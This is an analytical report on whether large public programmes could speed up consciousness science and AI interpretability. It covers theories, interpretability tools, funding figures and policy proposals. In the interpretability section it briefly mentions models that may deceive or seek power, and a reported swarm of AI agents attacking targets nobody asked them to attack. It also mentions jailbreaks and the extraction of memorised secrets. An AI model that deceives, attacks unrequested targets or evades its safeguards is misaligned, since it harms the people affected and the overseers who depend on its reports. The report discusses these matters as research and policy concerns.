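# Whether large public research programmes can speed up consciousness science and AI interpretability

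## The two sciences and what a concentrated programme would be

Consciousness science is the study of which physical systems have experiences, and why. Interpretability research is the study of how trained neural networks, especially the language models behind AI assistants, produce their outputs. Neither field has an accepted answer to its main question. Some researchers and policy groups want governments to fund one or both through large coordinated programmes, rather than the many small grants that support most academic science. Others expect such programmes to waste money, commit to weak ideas too early or create new dangers. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how earlier programmes turned out, and partly because they use the same terms differently. "Large programme" can mean anything from a few laboratories sharing a protocol to the Moon landings, and "speed up" has at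 least four meanings.

### Consciousness and its theories

A system is conscious if it has subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and most people assume there is nothing it is like to be a brick.

Doctors use the word "conscious" in another sense, usually to mean that a patient is awake and responsive rather than anaesthetised or comatose. This usage has clinical value, but *The No-Report Paradigm*, an article on experimental method, criticises it as uninformative about what it means to be conscious of something. Wakefulness also differs from experience. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, and researchers disagree about whether patients in a vegetative state, who have periods with their eyes open, experience anything.

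Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, and observers can measure it by performance. But good performance alone is weak evidence of conscious experience. According to *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, neuropsychologists working between the 1950s and the 1970s found patients who could carry out tasks on stimuli they did not consciously perceive. In blindsight, for instance, a person with damage to the visual cortex may point to an object correctly while denying that they see it. A more capable AI system is therefore not necessarily more conscious.

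Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found over 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. A handful dominate the discussion. Mudrik (2025) describes a public debate that the field's scholarly association held in 2022, where Stanislas Dehaene presented global neuronal workspace theory, Melanie Boly presented integrated information theory and Stephen Fleming presented higher-order theories, alongside a proponent of a fourth view.

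According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across many systems at once, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it. Proponents expect a sudden, late amplification of the signal, which they call ignition, and they think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a leading role in it.

Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a system's integrated cause-and-effect structure, meaning the power of the whole system to influence itself beyond what its parts could do separately. A number called phi measures the degree of integration. Under this theory, consciousness does not depend on what the system computes, so two machines could run the same program and only one of them be conscious.

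Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the person also has a representation of that state, either a thought about it or something like a perception of it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*). A perception of red without such a representation would still function, but unconsciously.

The evidence for any theory of consciousness comes largely from what people report. Investigators cannot have another person's experiences, so they rely on behaviour and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness*, give priority to the person's own account. A standard experiment, outlined in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compares the brain's response to a stimulus when participants report experiencing it with the response when they do not. For example, a researcher might flash a word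 so briefly that people see it on only some trials.

A brain signal or a forced-choice test can replace subjective reports only after someone has shown that it tracks experience and not something else, and *The Status and Future of Consciousness Research* notes that this calibration typically relies on subjective reports. Reporting also makes the data harder to interpret, because paying attention, deciding and preparing to press a button all produce brain activity that can overlap with or hide the activity related to experience. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* discusses this problem and attempts to do without reports. The field therefore lacks ground truth, an independently known right answer against which to check a method. The lack is worst for infants, animals and machines, whose reports are absent or hard to trust.

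The theories' core claims are also abstract. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, regard a direct test of either theory's core as difficult. Researchers can instead use current methods to test where and when proponents expect brain activity: in the prefrontal cortex for workspace theory, towards the back of the cortex for integrated information theory. If a prediction fails, its proponent may revise the location and keep the core. In a 2022 review of four families of theory, Seth and Bayne thought it unclear whether experiments could tell the current theories apart.

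### Looking inside a language model

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the steps the trained network follows and generally do not know what they are.

The outline of the computation is no mystery, though. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer an attention step moves information between token positions, and a second step, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the running list:

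activations after a layer = activations before it + attention output + perceptron output

The numbers at all these stages are the model's activations. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

Researchers with full access to a model can read every activation and overwrite any of them while the model runs, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. They still have to work out what the activations mean, and to do that it is important to distinguish correlation from cause.

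Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They found that a group of activation patterns associated with Texas was active inside the model on this prompt. This correlation has two possible explanations. The model may have worked in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or training may have stored a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", in which case the Texas patterns were active but did not affect the answer.

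To decide, the team changed the activations, suppressing the Texas patterns and switching on the California patterns they had identified on a matching prompt about Oakland. Although the prompt still contained the word "Dallas", the model now answered "Sacramento". The Texas patterns therefore helped cause the original answer, but they were not necessarily the only cause. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut operating alongside the two-step route. An intervention is much better evidence than a correlation, but it can still mislead. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions behind such experiments that researchers often leave unstated, for example that the altered components account for every causal pathway and that the alteration does not activate a normally dormant pathway.

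Three tools recur in this work. The first is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. To build one for Texas, researchers would collect many sentences, mark which ones concern Texas, record the activations for each and fit the classifier. Probes are simple to build, but they can only find concepts that somebody thought to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that a probe can predict a label from activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. The paper proposes using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm.

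A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, and a common explanation is that the model packs more concepts into its activations than it has neurons. The autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split the activations into many components, of which few are active at once. In its standard form, training minimises

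‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. Here h is the list of activations, ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and z holds the strengths of the components. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the components and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Afterwards a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate a component most strongly and gives it a name, such as "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of this method with 30 million components. Nothing in the formula guarantees that a component matches a single concept, or that the components together capture everything the model uses.

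A circuit is the set of components and connections in a network that produces a particular behaviour. The path from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a much simplified example. To find a circuit, researchers choose a task and represent the model as a graph. They then copy activations from one run into another to see which parts of the graph change the answer, and run further experiments to work out what each part does. Finally, they check whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, whether it contains unnecessary parts, and whether anything outside it contributes to the behaviour.

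All this assumes there is a sensible way to divide a network into parts, and researchers have not agreed on one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a single correct division exists; different ones may suit different purposes. This is awkward for a funder, because paying for one shared set of tools also means backing one way of dividing networks.

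Interpretability has better access to ground truth than consciousness science does. Sharkey and colleagues describe small networks whose weights researchers set by hand or compile from a known program, so the right explanation is known in advance. Success on these networks may not fully carry over to large models.

### Forms of public funding

Governments can spend the same sum on research in ways that give individual researchers more or less control. Investigator grants give the most control to the researcher, who proposes and directs the project, while other scientists in the field choose which proposals get money. The US National Science Foundation supports much of its research this way.

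A research network increases contact between researchers who stay at their own universities and keep working on their own questions. Its funding pays for meetings, exchanges and some joint work. One such network, the Brain, Mind, and Consciousness programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, includes Cleeremans in Brussels, Mudrik in Tel Aviv and Seth in Sussex.

Members of a consortium with a shared protocol give up some freedom by agreeing on a question, a design and an analysis plan. Several laboratories then run the same experiment. Ferrante and colleagues worked this way with supporters of both theories they tested. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design the study together and fix their predictions in advance.

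The next kind is the managed programme, in which the funder rather than the scientists has authority over the direction of the work. The best-known funder of this kind is DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A manager sets a technical goal, selects teams to pursue it, gives them milestones and can stop funding those that miss them.

A dedicated institute goes further by employing the researchers itself. Its director, permanent staff and equipment let it take on engineering that no university group could sustain, but also make it hard to close. The single-mission project is the most concentrated form. Apollo, the American programme of the 1960s and early 1970s to put people on the Moon, had one goal, a deadline and a central agency that directed contractors across the country, and everyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

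In this report, a concentrated programme means research money committed to one stated aim under common direction, with shared tools, data or milestones. This definition excludes investigator grants of any size and most networks, but includes consortia with small budgets. How much to spend and whether to concentrate the spending are separate choices, so an argument for more money does not by itself support common direction.

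Some funding instruments fall outside this scale. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments as well as grants. In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not exist yet. With a prize or a purchase promise, the funder specifies a result and lets whoever attempts it decide how to organise the work. This works only if the result can be specified, and the memo concedes that a ranking of AI systems by interpretability is currently hard to define.

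### Four meanings of "speed up"

A programme speeds up a science if it makes something happen sooner than it otherwise would have. Its additionality is the research that would not have been done, or would have been done later, without the programme. For example, if a government pays for a tool that a company would have built in the same year anyway, the funding does not speed up the science.

Funding most easily increases the number of papers, because it pays for researchers' time. But a field can publish more without narrowing its range of approaches, as the roughly 200 approaches to consciousness suggest, and a funder cannot tell from the number of publications whether the field has narrowed.

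In a stronger sense, the phrase means developing better tools. Lindsey and colleagues compare their methods to the microscope, which let biologists see cells for the first time. Tools can also be shared. Several groups have published trained sparse autoencoders for openly available language models, so others can use them without training their own. Consciousness researchers have begun to release brain-imaging data from several sites for anyone to analyse. The gain depends on whether a tool measures what its users believe it measures.

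A science also moves faster if it drops wrong ideas earlier, and consciousness research has plenty of room to improve at this. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite an analysis of experiments on theories of consciousness, which found that 15% challenged a theory and only 7% tested more than one. A programme could raise both percentages even if the number of papers fell. In interpretability, the ideas to eliminate are more often explanations of particular networks, and Sharkey and colleagues point to several that looked convincing but later turned out to be false.

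Speeding up a science can also mean answering its main question sooner, which is probably what the public would take the phrase to mean. For consciousness, the answer would be an account good enough to support judgements about which patients, animals or machines have experiences. For interpretability, Sharkey and colleagues' standard is understanding a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. More papers and better tools may help, but a programme could produce plenty of both without reaching these answers any sooner. It might also be hard to tell when a question has been answered. Barez and colleagues list how to define a successful result among interpretability's open questions.

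## The case that consciousness science lacks money and organisation

Consciousness researchers have proposed hundreds of theories and discarded almost none. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who helped to develop integrated information theory, thinks this is because hardly anyone has paid for the work of ruling theories out. He argued this in *We Consciousness Researchers Have Failed You*, an April 2026 essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. The question may instead be too hard for present-day science, but if Hoel is right, a government could speed up the field by funding and organising it properly.

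### Hoel's argument

Hoel writes that behaviourism and logical positivism made consciousness a disreputable subject for scientists for half a century or more, a period he calls the "consciousness winter". Behaviourists wanted psychology to deal only with observable behaviour, and logical positivists dismissed claims that nobody could verify. In his account, the winter ended in the 1990s, when Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman, both Nobel laureates, used their standing to make the subject acceptable again. The field's two main conferences began in the mid-1990s. By this reckoning, modern science has worked on the problem for about thirty years, though people often say that humanity has failed at it for 2,000.

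Some research on consciousness continued through the field's so-called winter. Although the modern field is commonly dated to the 1990s, *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) traces today's research back to earlier studies of neurological patients. According to *Integrating consciousness science with cognitive neuroscience* (2024), when psychologists abandoned behaviourism, they set up separate subdisciplines for perception, attention, memory, language and emotion. Consciousness research revived later, when those subdisciplines already had their own specialists.

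A researcher can invent a theory of consciousness for nothing, but testing one takes equipment, participants, staff and time. When money is short, researchers do the cheaper work, so theories multiply. Hoel adds that even if one of these theories is correct, nobody can tell which, so another theory is worth very little. He wants methods for testing many theories together and institutions large enough to apply them.

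Hoel illustrates the lack of money by comparing the field with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which costs roughly a billion dollars a year. He also looks at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which he calls the largest funder of science in the United States. Of 103,280 grants that NIH awarded in 2007–2017, he counts five on the contents of consciousness, and he guesses that they came to "a couple million dollars" at most. He mentions twelve more, on states of consciousness, in a footnote.

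This explains well why there are so many theories. It is less useful for predicting what money would achieve, because a field short of funds could also be held back by other obstacles, including the lack of ground truth. A reply under the essay, apparently by Hoel, suggests that $100 million might give a surprisingly high chance of solving the problem, but offers no calculation.

Hoel has acted on his argument by founding Bicameral Labs, a nonprofit research institute. In *My New Org to Solve Consciousness (or Die Trying)*, he mentions earlier support from DARPA, the Army Research Office and the Templeton Foundation, and he does not claim that his ideas were impossible to fund. He complains about problems that even a well-funded researcher could face. He says that universities reward separate papers, citations and experiments small enough for one laboratory, and that everyone is always preparing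 the next grant application.

The institute plans to narrow the range of admissible theories, largely through what Hoel calls the substitution argument, which compares systems that behave identically but differ inside. This is mostly logic and mathematics, so by Hoel's own account of costs it should be cheap. If it works, some of the work of ruling out theories may not need a large programme.

### Where the count of five grants comes from

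Hoel cites no source for his count. It probably comes from *Opportunities and challenges for a maturing science of consciousness* (Michel, Beck and colleagues, 2019), a joint statement by 58 researchers. They looked at NIH grants over the same years and made the same distinction between states and contents. A state is a person's overall condition, such as being awake, asleep or anaesthetised. Contents are particular experiences, such as seeing a red rose.

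According to the statement, the European Research Council awarded 0.25% of its grants in that period to projects on consciousness, and the proportion at NIH was one-tenth of that. One-tenth of 0.25% of 103,280 grants would be about 26, but Hoel's five and twelve add up to 17. Rounding could account for much of the difference.

Neither Hoel's essay nor the main text of the 2019 statement explains how grants were counted as being about consciousness, though the statement refers readers to a supplementary note. The method could change the answer a great deal, because searching titles for the word "consciousness" would find different projects from reading every abstract on vision, sleep and pain.

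Hoel's guess about value is easier to check. NIH's standard research grant, the R01, funds a project for several years. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, one R01 on attention received $366,850 in 2000 and $399,234 in 2003, and a later R01, *Thalamocortical Dynamics and Consciousness*, received $393,417 in 2020. At $400,000 a year for five years, one grant costs $2 million and five cost $10 million, so Hoel's figure would cover only one. It could be right for all five if they were small exploratory grants, or if each annual payment was counted as a separate grant. Otherwise, it is probably too low by a factor of four or five.

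On the same assumptions, the twelve grants on states add $24 million, for a total of $34 million over the decade. CERN would have spent about 300 times as much. So Hoel's arithmetic is off, but his contrast still holds.

### Relevant research under other names

A more serious difficulty is that the count leaves out the twelve grants on states, which Hoel sets aside as more clinical and probably less relevant. Yet the stated goal of NIH's *Neuroimaging of Anesthetic Modulation of Human Consciousness*, a University of Michigan project that received $516,464 in 2024, is to understand the neural basis of human consciousness. Its investigators also question the division between states and contents, pointing out that recent definitions of a conscious state include whatever enables a person to have contents.

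Other anaesthesia projects also come close to the central question. In *Thalamocortical Dynamics and Consciousness*, researchers gave monkeys the anaesthetic propofol to find out which changes in the cortex matter for loss of consciousness. One hypothesis was that the drug disrupts feedback from the frontal cortex, which workspace theorists give a leading role. The team also planned to stimulate the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to see whether that restored consciousness. NIH's *Mechanisms of Loss, Recovery and Disorders of Consciousness* began in 2014, runs until 2027 and received $593,857 in 2024. Even at half that rate, thirteen years would cost nearly $4 million, more than Hoel's estimate for all five grants on contents.

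Some relevant work never uses the word "consciousness". In the NIH project *Meso-microscale physiology and dynamics of slow network fluctuations*, Robert Knight studies epilepsy patients in hospital while their thoughts drift from topic to topic, stay on a chosen goal or return to something personally important. The project record describes this as a study of internal attention. Knight also signed the 2019 statement, which lists mind-wandering among the areas that consciousness research has opened up. Whether the count includes an experiment like this can therefore depend on the wording of the application.

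A count of grants also leaves out research that NIH carries out itself. NIMH, its mental health institute, has a brain-imaging group that studies the neural mechanisms of consciousness. And the University of Michigan's centre for consciousness science, whose topics include sleep, anaesthesia and workspace theory, reports "robust support" from NIH on the university's *Consciousness Science Research* page.

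The true total is therefore larger than $34 million, but nobody has established by how much. Michel and colleagues would still dispute that the field is well funded. They describe it as a common misconception that research on attention, memory and perception already covers the contents of consciousness, since experiments have shown that consciousness can be separated from many of these processes. For example, a study in which people attend to one of two clearly visible patterns can show how attention changes an experience, but it does not compare seeing something with not seeing it, because both patterns stay visible throughout. The records suggest that NIH has funded a good deal of neighbouring research but very little that makes this comparison.

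### How proposals fail in American review

*An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018) covered 249 people, about 40% of them experts on consciousness. Of these respondents, 36% thought funding was harder to obtain for consciousness science than for other parts of neuroscience. This view was more common in North America than in Europe.

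The survey gives some evidence that lack of rigour isn't the only reason reviewers reject the proposals. Respondents rated consciousness research as less rigorous than other neuroscience, by 34% to 8%, but more rigorous than social neuroscience, by 33% to 10%. They still thought that social neuroscientists had an easier time getting grants. These are the opinions of people who answered an advertisement on social media, with no award rates to support them.

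The Fund Consciousness Science! project received $234,000 from a private charity, according to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Aligning Consciousness Research with US Funding Mechanisms*. In March 2022 the organisers brought 20 early-career consciousness scientists to Washington for two days to meet seven researchers who had won federal grants and four programme officers, who oversee particular funding lines at NIH, the National Science Foundation and the research offices of the Navy and Air Force. The scientists pitched projects in groups and revised them after criticism. Eight projects then shared about $150,000 for pilot data, which the scientists could use in a full application.

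In *Aligning consciousness science and U.S. funding agency priorities*, Bradford, Shen and colleagues (2024) report what the organisers learned and blame much of the trouble on vocabulary. Reviewers seldom come from consciousness science, and "consciousness" may suggest wakefulness to one and sentience to another. Terms such as "qualia" and "supervenience" add to the confusion. Proposals also have to fit an existing programme. The four officers named interests such as attention and learning, neural coding, neurotechnology and the overlap between neuroscience and AI. A consciousness project could fit several of these, but a reviewer from outside the field may not see how unless the applicant explains it.

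If that diagnosis is correct, the remedy is better writing, which costs almost nothing. But the evidence for the diagnosis is thin, because it comes from the advice of people who know the system, and nobody analysed a set of rejected proposals. Success rates at these agencies are typically 10 to 20%, so most applications fail in every field. The organisers had planned to compare attendees' later grant success with that of similar scientists who did not attend, but the 2024 article contains no such comparison.

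Bradford and colleagues advise applicants to propose original designs because agencies do not typically fund pure replications. Rewording an application cannot fix that problem. A field with too many theories and disputed results needs people to repeat experiments, and the ordinary grant system gives them little reason to.

Bradford and colleagues also compare countries, using a catalogue of experiments that bear on theories of consciousness. About 75% of the studies include a European site and 32% an American one. Studies done only in the United States with government money make up just over 7% of the catalogue, while those done only in Europe with government money make up over 34%. They take this as a sign that American public funding is poor. But only about 10% of the studies were done solely in the United States, and governments paid for roughly seven in ten of those, so the gap is mainly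 due to how few studies American laboratories carry out alone. Lack of money may well be the reason they do so few, since an experiment that nobody funds never enters the catalogue, but these percentages can't show that.

The European figures are also a problem for Hoel. Michel and colleagues describe public funding in Europe as relatively healthy, and European laboratories take part in most of the experiments on theories, yet the habits Hoel complains about persist. According to the analysis that Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth cite, researchers designed only 35% of such experiments in advance to test a theory's predictions, and the rates of challenge and comparison were low, as described earlier. More grants of the usual kind would probably produce more of the same studies, which weakens the argument for money alone and strengthens the one for organising the work differently.

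### What researchers ask for, and why now

The 58 signatories of the 2019 statement asked for less than Hoel does. They wanted funders to recognise consciousness science as an indispensable area of biomedical research, and their reasons were largely medical. Treatments for anxiety, for example, may need to address the fear a patient feels as well as its bodily and behavioural signs. They also said that because grants are scarce, universities hesitate to create posts in a subject they regard as unfundable, and young researchers feel pushed to switch fields.

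The signatories gave more pointed advice on private money. They asked foundations to use open peer review by experts without conflicts of interest, while admitting that such experts are hard to find in a small field. They also warned against projects of "unrealistic ambition", such as trying to settle on a complete theory of consciousness that goes beyond what anyone can test in the near future. Hoel, by contrast, wants "a straight shot all the way through to the end". Both sides think the field is underfunded, but they would spend the money quite differently. Investigator grants and university posts could provide most of what the signatories request.

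In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth call the problem of consciousness pressing because AI and other technologies are advancing rapidly. They hope above all for a test that would help people judge which systems are conscious. The candidates include infants, unresponsive patients, fetuses, animals, AI systems, organoids (small pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory) and xenobots (tiny machines built from living cells). People are already making some of these systems without knowing whether they are conscious.

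Hoel describes the harm of not knowing whether chatbots are conscious. If they feel nothing, a student who falls in love with one is being misled, and scientists cannot tell him so. If they do have experiences, they deserve protections that no legal system gives them. A mistake in either direction could be serious, and an answer would be more useful before habits and laws have formed.

This is a reason to want faster progress, whether or not money can buy it. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth do think the way researchers work makes a difference. They expect breakthroughs to come partly from adversarial collaborations and large studies across many laboratories, and they want work within single laboratories to continue as well. They also mention that in 1902 a biologist named Minot urged readers of *Science* to take up consciousness as a strictly biological problem, and they remark that some articles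 from that time read almost as if written today.

### The planned NIH network

The closest thing to an official US response is a plan for a research network. An NIH advisory council approved the concept on 17 April 2026. Under the NIH Blueprint for Neuroscience, 14 NIH institutes, centres and offices collaborate on projects on the nervous system (NIH, 2026).

The plan grew out of a three-day workshop that NIH and the National Science Foundation held in June 2023. *Next frontiers in consciousness research* is about this workshop. According to NIH, the workshop revealed a somewhat fragmented field. Researchers worked separately, partly because they defined consciousness differently and preferred different experiments.

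The network would therefore try to align definitions and standards. Its members would identify the most promising experimental designs and model systems, evaluate the available measures of consciousness, and determine which best reflect intact or disturbed brain function. They would also address ethical questions and run workshops and visiting-scholar schemes, so that an anaesthetist, for example, could train with philosophers or sleep researchers. NIH states that the network is to strengthen and connect existing research "rather than support discrete, hypothesis-driven projects".

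This choice makes sense because a common vocabulary would help with the confusion that Bradford and colleagues found among reviewers, and no single laboratory has much incentive to produce one. If two teams measure awareness differently, it is hard to tell whether their results conflict. Shared standards also let NIH support the whole field without choosing between theories.

Agreed measures would make theories easier to compare, but the network would not run the experiments that could refute them, which Hoel thinks matter most. An agreed measure could still be invalid. For example, a brain signal that separates anaesthetised patients from waking ones may track only alertness. The plan also covers only humans and focuses on conditions such as coma, delirium, dementia and insomnia. It includes AI only as a source of expertise, so the network would largely leave aside the question of whether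 machines can be conscious.

The approval also allows NIH staff only to develop a call for applications and does not provide funding. The concept specifies no budget, number of awards or application date, so in April 2026 the network was still a plan. It could become a small concentrated programme, as defined here, because its members would share an aim and build common tools, but that depends on how much money NIH provides and who directs the network.

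### Private money

Foundations have done more than governments to fund coordinated tests. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* describes a $30 million commitment to consciousness research, mainly for up to five large adversarial collaborations. That is close to the $34 million estimated above for all 17 NIH grants. Hoel's remark that no one has tried throwing money at the problem "at all" is therefore too strong, although $30 million would fund CERN's operations for only about eleven days.

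The James S. McDonnell Foundation's *Reconstructing consciousness and cognition, Phase 2* is a research grant to the University of Michigan for a project led by George Mashour, another signatory of the 2019 statement. The University of Arizona's *$2M gift establishes endowed chair* reports that a donor paid for a professorship in consciousness studies. An endowed chair doesn't fund a particular experiment, but it creates a lasting job, which the signatories thought the field badly needed.

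Private funders have also taken up machine consciousness. Through the *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*, three funders (The Navigation Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy) invited applications for work on whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. They offered research fellowships with access to computing power, stipends for people spending a few months moving into the subject, and money for new organisations and applied projects. Applications have closed, and Longview's announcement gives no sums, so the consortium's size is hard to compare with NIH's spending. The consortium covers a question that the NIH plan mostly leaves out. It also brings in people from other fields, whereas Fund Consciousness Science! helped people already working in consciousness science.

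In the 2018 survey, 47% of respondents thought public funding was better for the field's healthy development, and 6% preferred private funding. Michel and colleagues suspected that respondents feared private donors would get their picture of the field from popular media. The survey gives some grounds for that worry. Global workspace theory was the favourite overall, at about 28%, but non-experts most often favoured integrated information theory, at 22%, and Michel and colleagues suspected that heavy media promotion was one reason. When a single foundation's commitment is about as large as a decade of identifiable NIH grants, a donor's favourite theory can greatly affect which experiments take place.

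## The case that governments should fund interpretability at scale

Interpretability has rich backers that consciousness science lacks. Several companies that build large language models employ teams to study how the models work, so advocates of public funding have to explain why private funding is not enough. They argue that models are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them, and that companies have little reason to produce knowledge that would help everyone else. They also say that universities lack the computing power and access to take over, and that governments are starting to depend on systems whose failures they cannot predict.

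### Amodei's timing argument

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He wanted researchers to develop something like a brain scan for AI, which developers would run on a finished model to find out whether it tends to deceive people or seek power, and where its safeguards are weak. He thought watching how a model behaves was not enough, because if the model is deceptive, its behaviour is not reliable evidence of whether it deceives people.

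In that essay, from April 2025, he said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5–10 years, that is, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If he was right on both counts, people could be using extremely capable systems for three years or more before they can check them reliably. Anthropic's more ambitious goal was to have methods that reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

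These are one executive's guesses, and he gives no calculation for them. The Federation of American Scientists memo attributes the 5–10 year projection to "AI companies", which makes one person's guess sound like an industry consensus. Amodei was also describing the field's "current trajectory", so his range already accounts for what companies were spending in 2025. Justifying a public programme on these grounds would require an estimate of how much sooner the work would finish with government money, and neither Amodei nor the memo gives one. If very powerful AI arrives in 2027 and a programme brings reliable diagnosis forward from 2032 to 2030, the period of having such AI without reliable diagnosis shrinks from five years to three, which would be very valuable. A programme that brought the date forward by only two months would be much harder to defend, though perhaps not worthless, since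 Amodei thinks every partial advance makes some problems easier to find.

Amodei has since become more worried. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He now thinks that developers must not only invest in risk prevention but also slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, traces this reversal to two developments: AI systems are now helping to build their successors across the industry, and a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The two years in Ball's title would end in September 2028, well before 2030, but they do not replace the earlier range because they are a request for more time, not a prediction of when the work will be done.

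*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. A slowdown would strengthen the case for funding in one respect, because extra time is useful only if people spend it on research, but it would also make the money less urgent. If nobody slows down, a government programme that takes years to organise could deliver its results too late.

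Amodei's 2025 essay is odd support for a funding programme, because he did not ask governments for research money. He asked them to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. His argument gives a reason to want the research sooner, but whether governments should pay for it depends on what companies would do without public funding.

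### Why companies might do too little

Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy research organisation, put the economic argument to a committee of the US House of Representatives in October 2023. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI worldwide, but Watney (2023), in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, argued that the government should add to this because of a market failure. He said companies naturally put less time into a general understanding of how models make decisions than into finding commercial uses for them.

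Suppose a method for checking explanations of neural networks would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost. But if the method becomes public as soon as it exists, a company that develops it alone loses $6 million, while its four rivals gain $4 million each for nothing. Every company therefore waits for another to act. No company counts the benefit to hospitals, regulators and the public, which makes the underinvestment worse.

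The companies could avoid this problem by keeping their results secret, and they may have good reason to. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations. Mortgage lenders, for instance, must by law be able to explain their decisions. He told competitors who disliked this to invest more themselves. If he is right about the demand, companies will fund a good deal of interpretability research, but they will prefer results they can sell or withhold, and several may pay to discover the same thing.

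How badly the market fails therefore depends on the kind of research. Anthropic published the study of Dallas and Austin described earlier, so companies do give some knowledge away. But they have less to gain from repeating a rival's experiment, or from building a test on which their own methods might do badly. Watney similarly complained that companies tend to publicise the AI performance tests that make their models look good.

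Watney argued that universities lack the computing power for this kind of work. He supported a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power that only large companies could afford at the time. Amodei is less concerned. He thinks many parts of interpretability don't need huge computational resources and that the field suits academics well. The two views are compatible because studying a small open model takes little computing power, while splitting a commercial model's activations into tens of millions of components takes much more.

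Lack of access to models may limit interpretability research more than lack of computing power. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, give the example of "reasoning" models, which work through a long internal monologue before they answer. In early 2025, interpretability researchers were concentrating on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. Bau and colleagues considered OpenAI's reasoning models superior, but OpenAI did not let outsiders see the internal calculations, and a larger grant would not have changed that.

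### Governments as users of AI

A government can also have reason to fund research because its own needs as a customer are unusual. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a report on research challenges in national security, is largely about such needs. Military and intelligence agencies want AI that can work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise, connect to old computer systems and pass strict certification. DARPA thinks companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return.

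The Federation of American Scientists memo gives more everyday examples of what could go wrong. A model may advise a diplomat using facts that have gone out of date since its training. It may have memorised secret documents, which an attacker could extract. Users can also word requests to get around a model's safeguards, and developers can find these tricks, known as jailbreaks, only by trial and error. The memo's author hopes that a better understanding of models would let developers correct a stored fact, delete a secret or block whole classes of jailbreak. Developers can already try to correct facts and delete secrets, but their methods tend to damage the model's performance.

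This argument shows that governments need reliable systems, but not that interpretability is the best way to get them, and the memo acknowledges that evaluations and control measures are needed too. Some researchers doubt that interpretability will ever be a highly reliable safeguard, as in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei. An agency that cannot foresee how a model will fail might get more for its money by testing the model more thoroughly or declining to use it.

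### Three requests to Washington

Watney asked for the most ambitious programme, a government effort as large as the Human Genome Project to chart what happens inside advanced AI systems. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect. One weakness is that interpretability researchers still disagree about how to divide a network into parts, whereas the genome project's scientists knew what they were trying to read.

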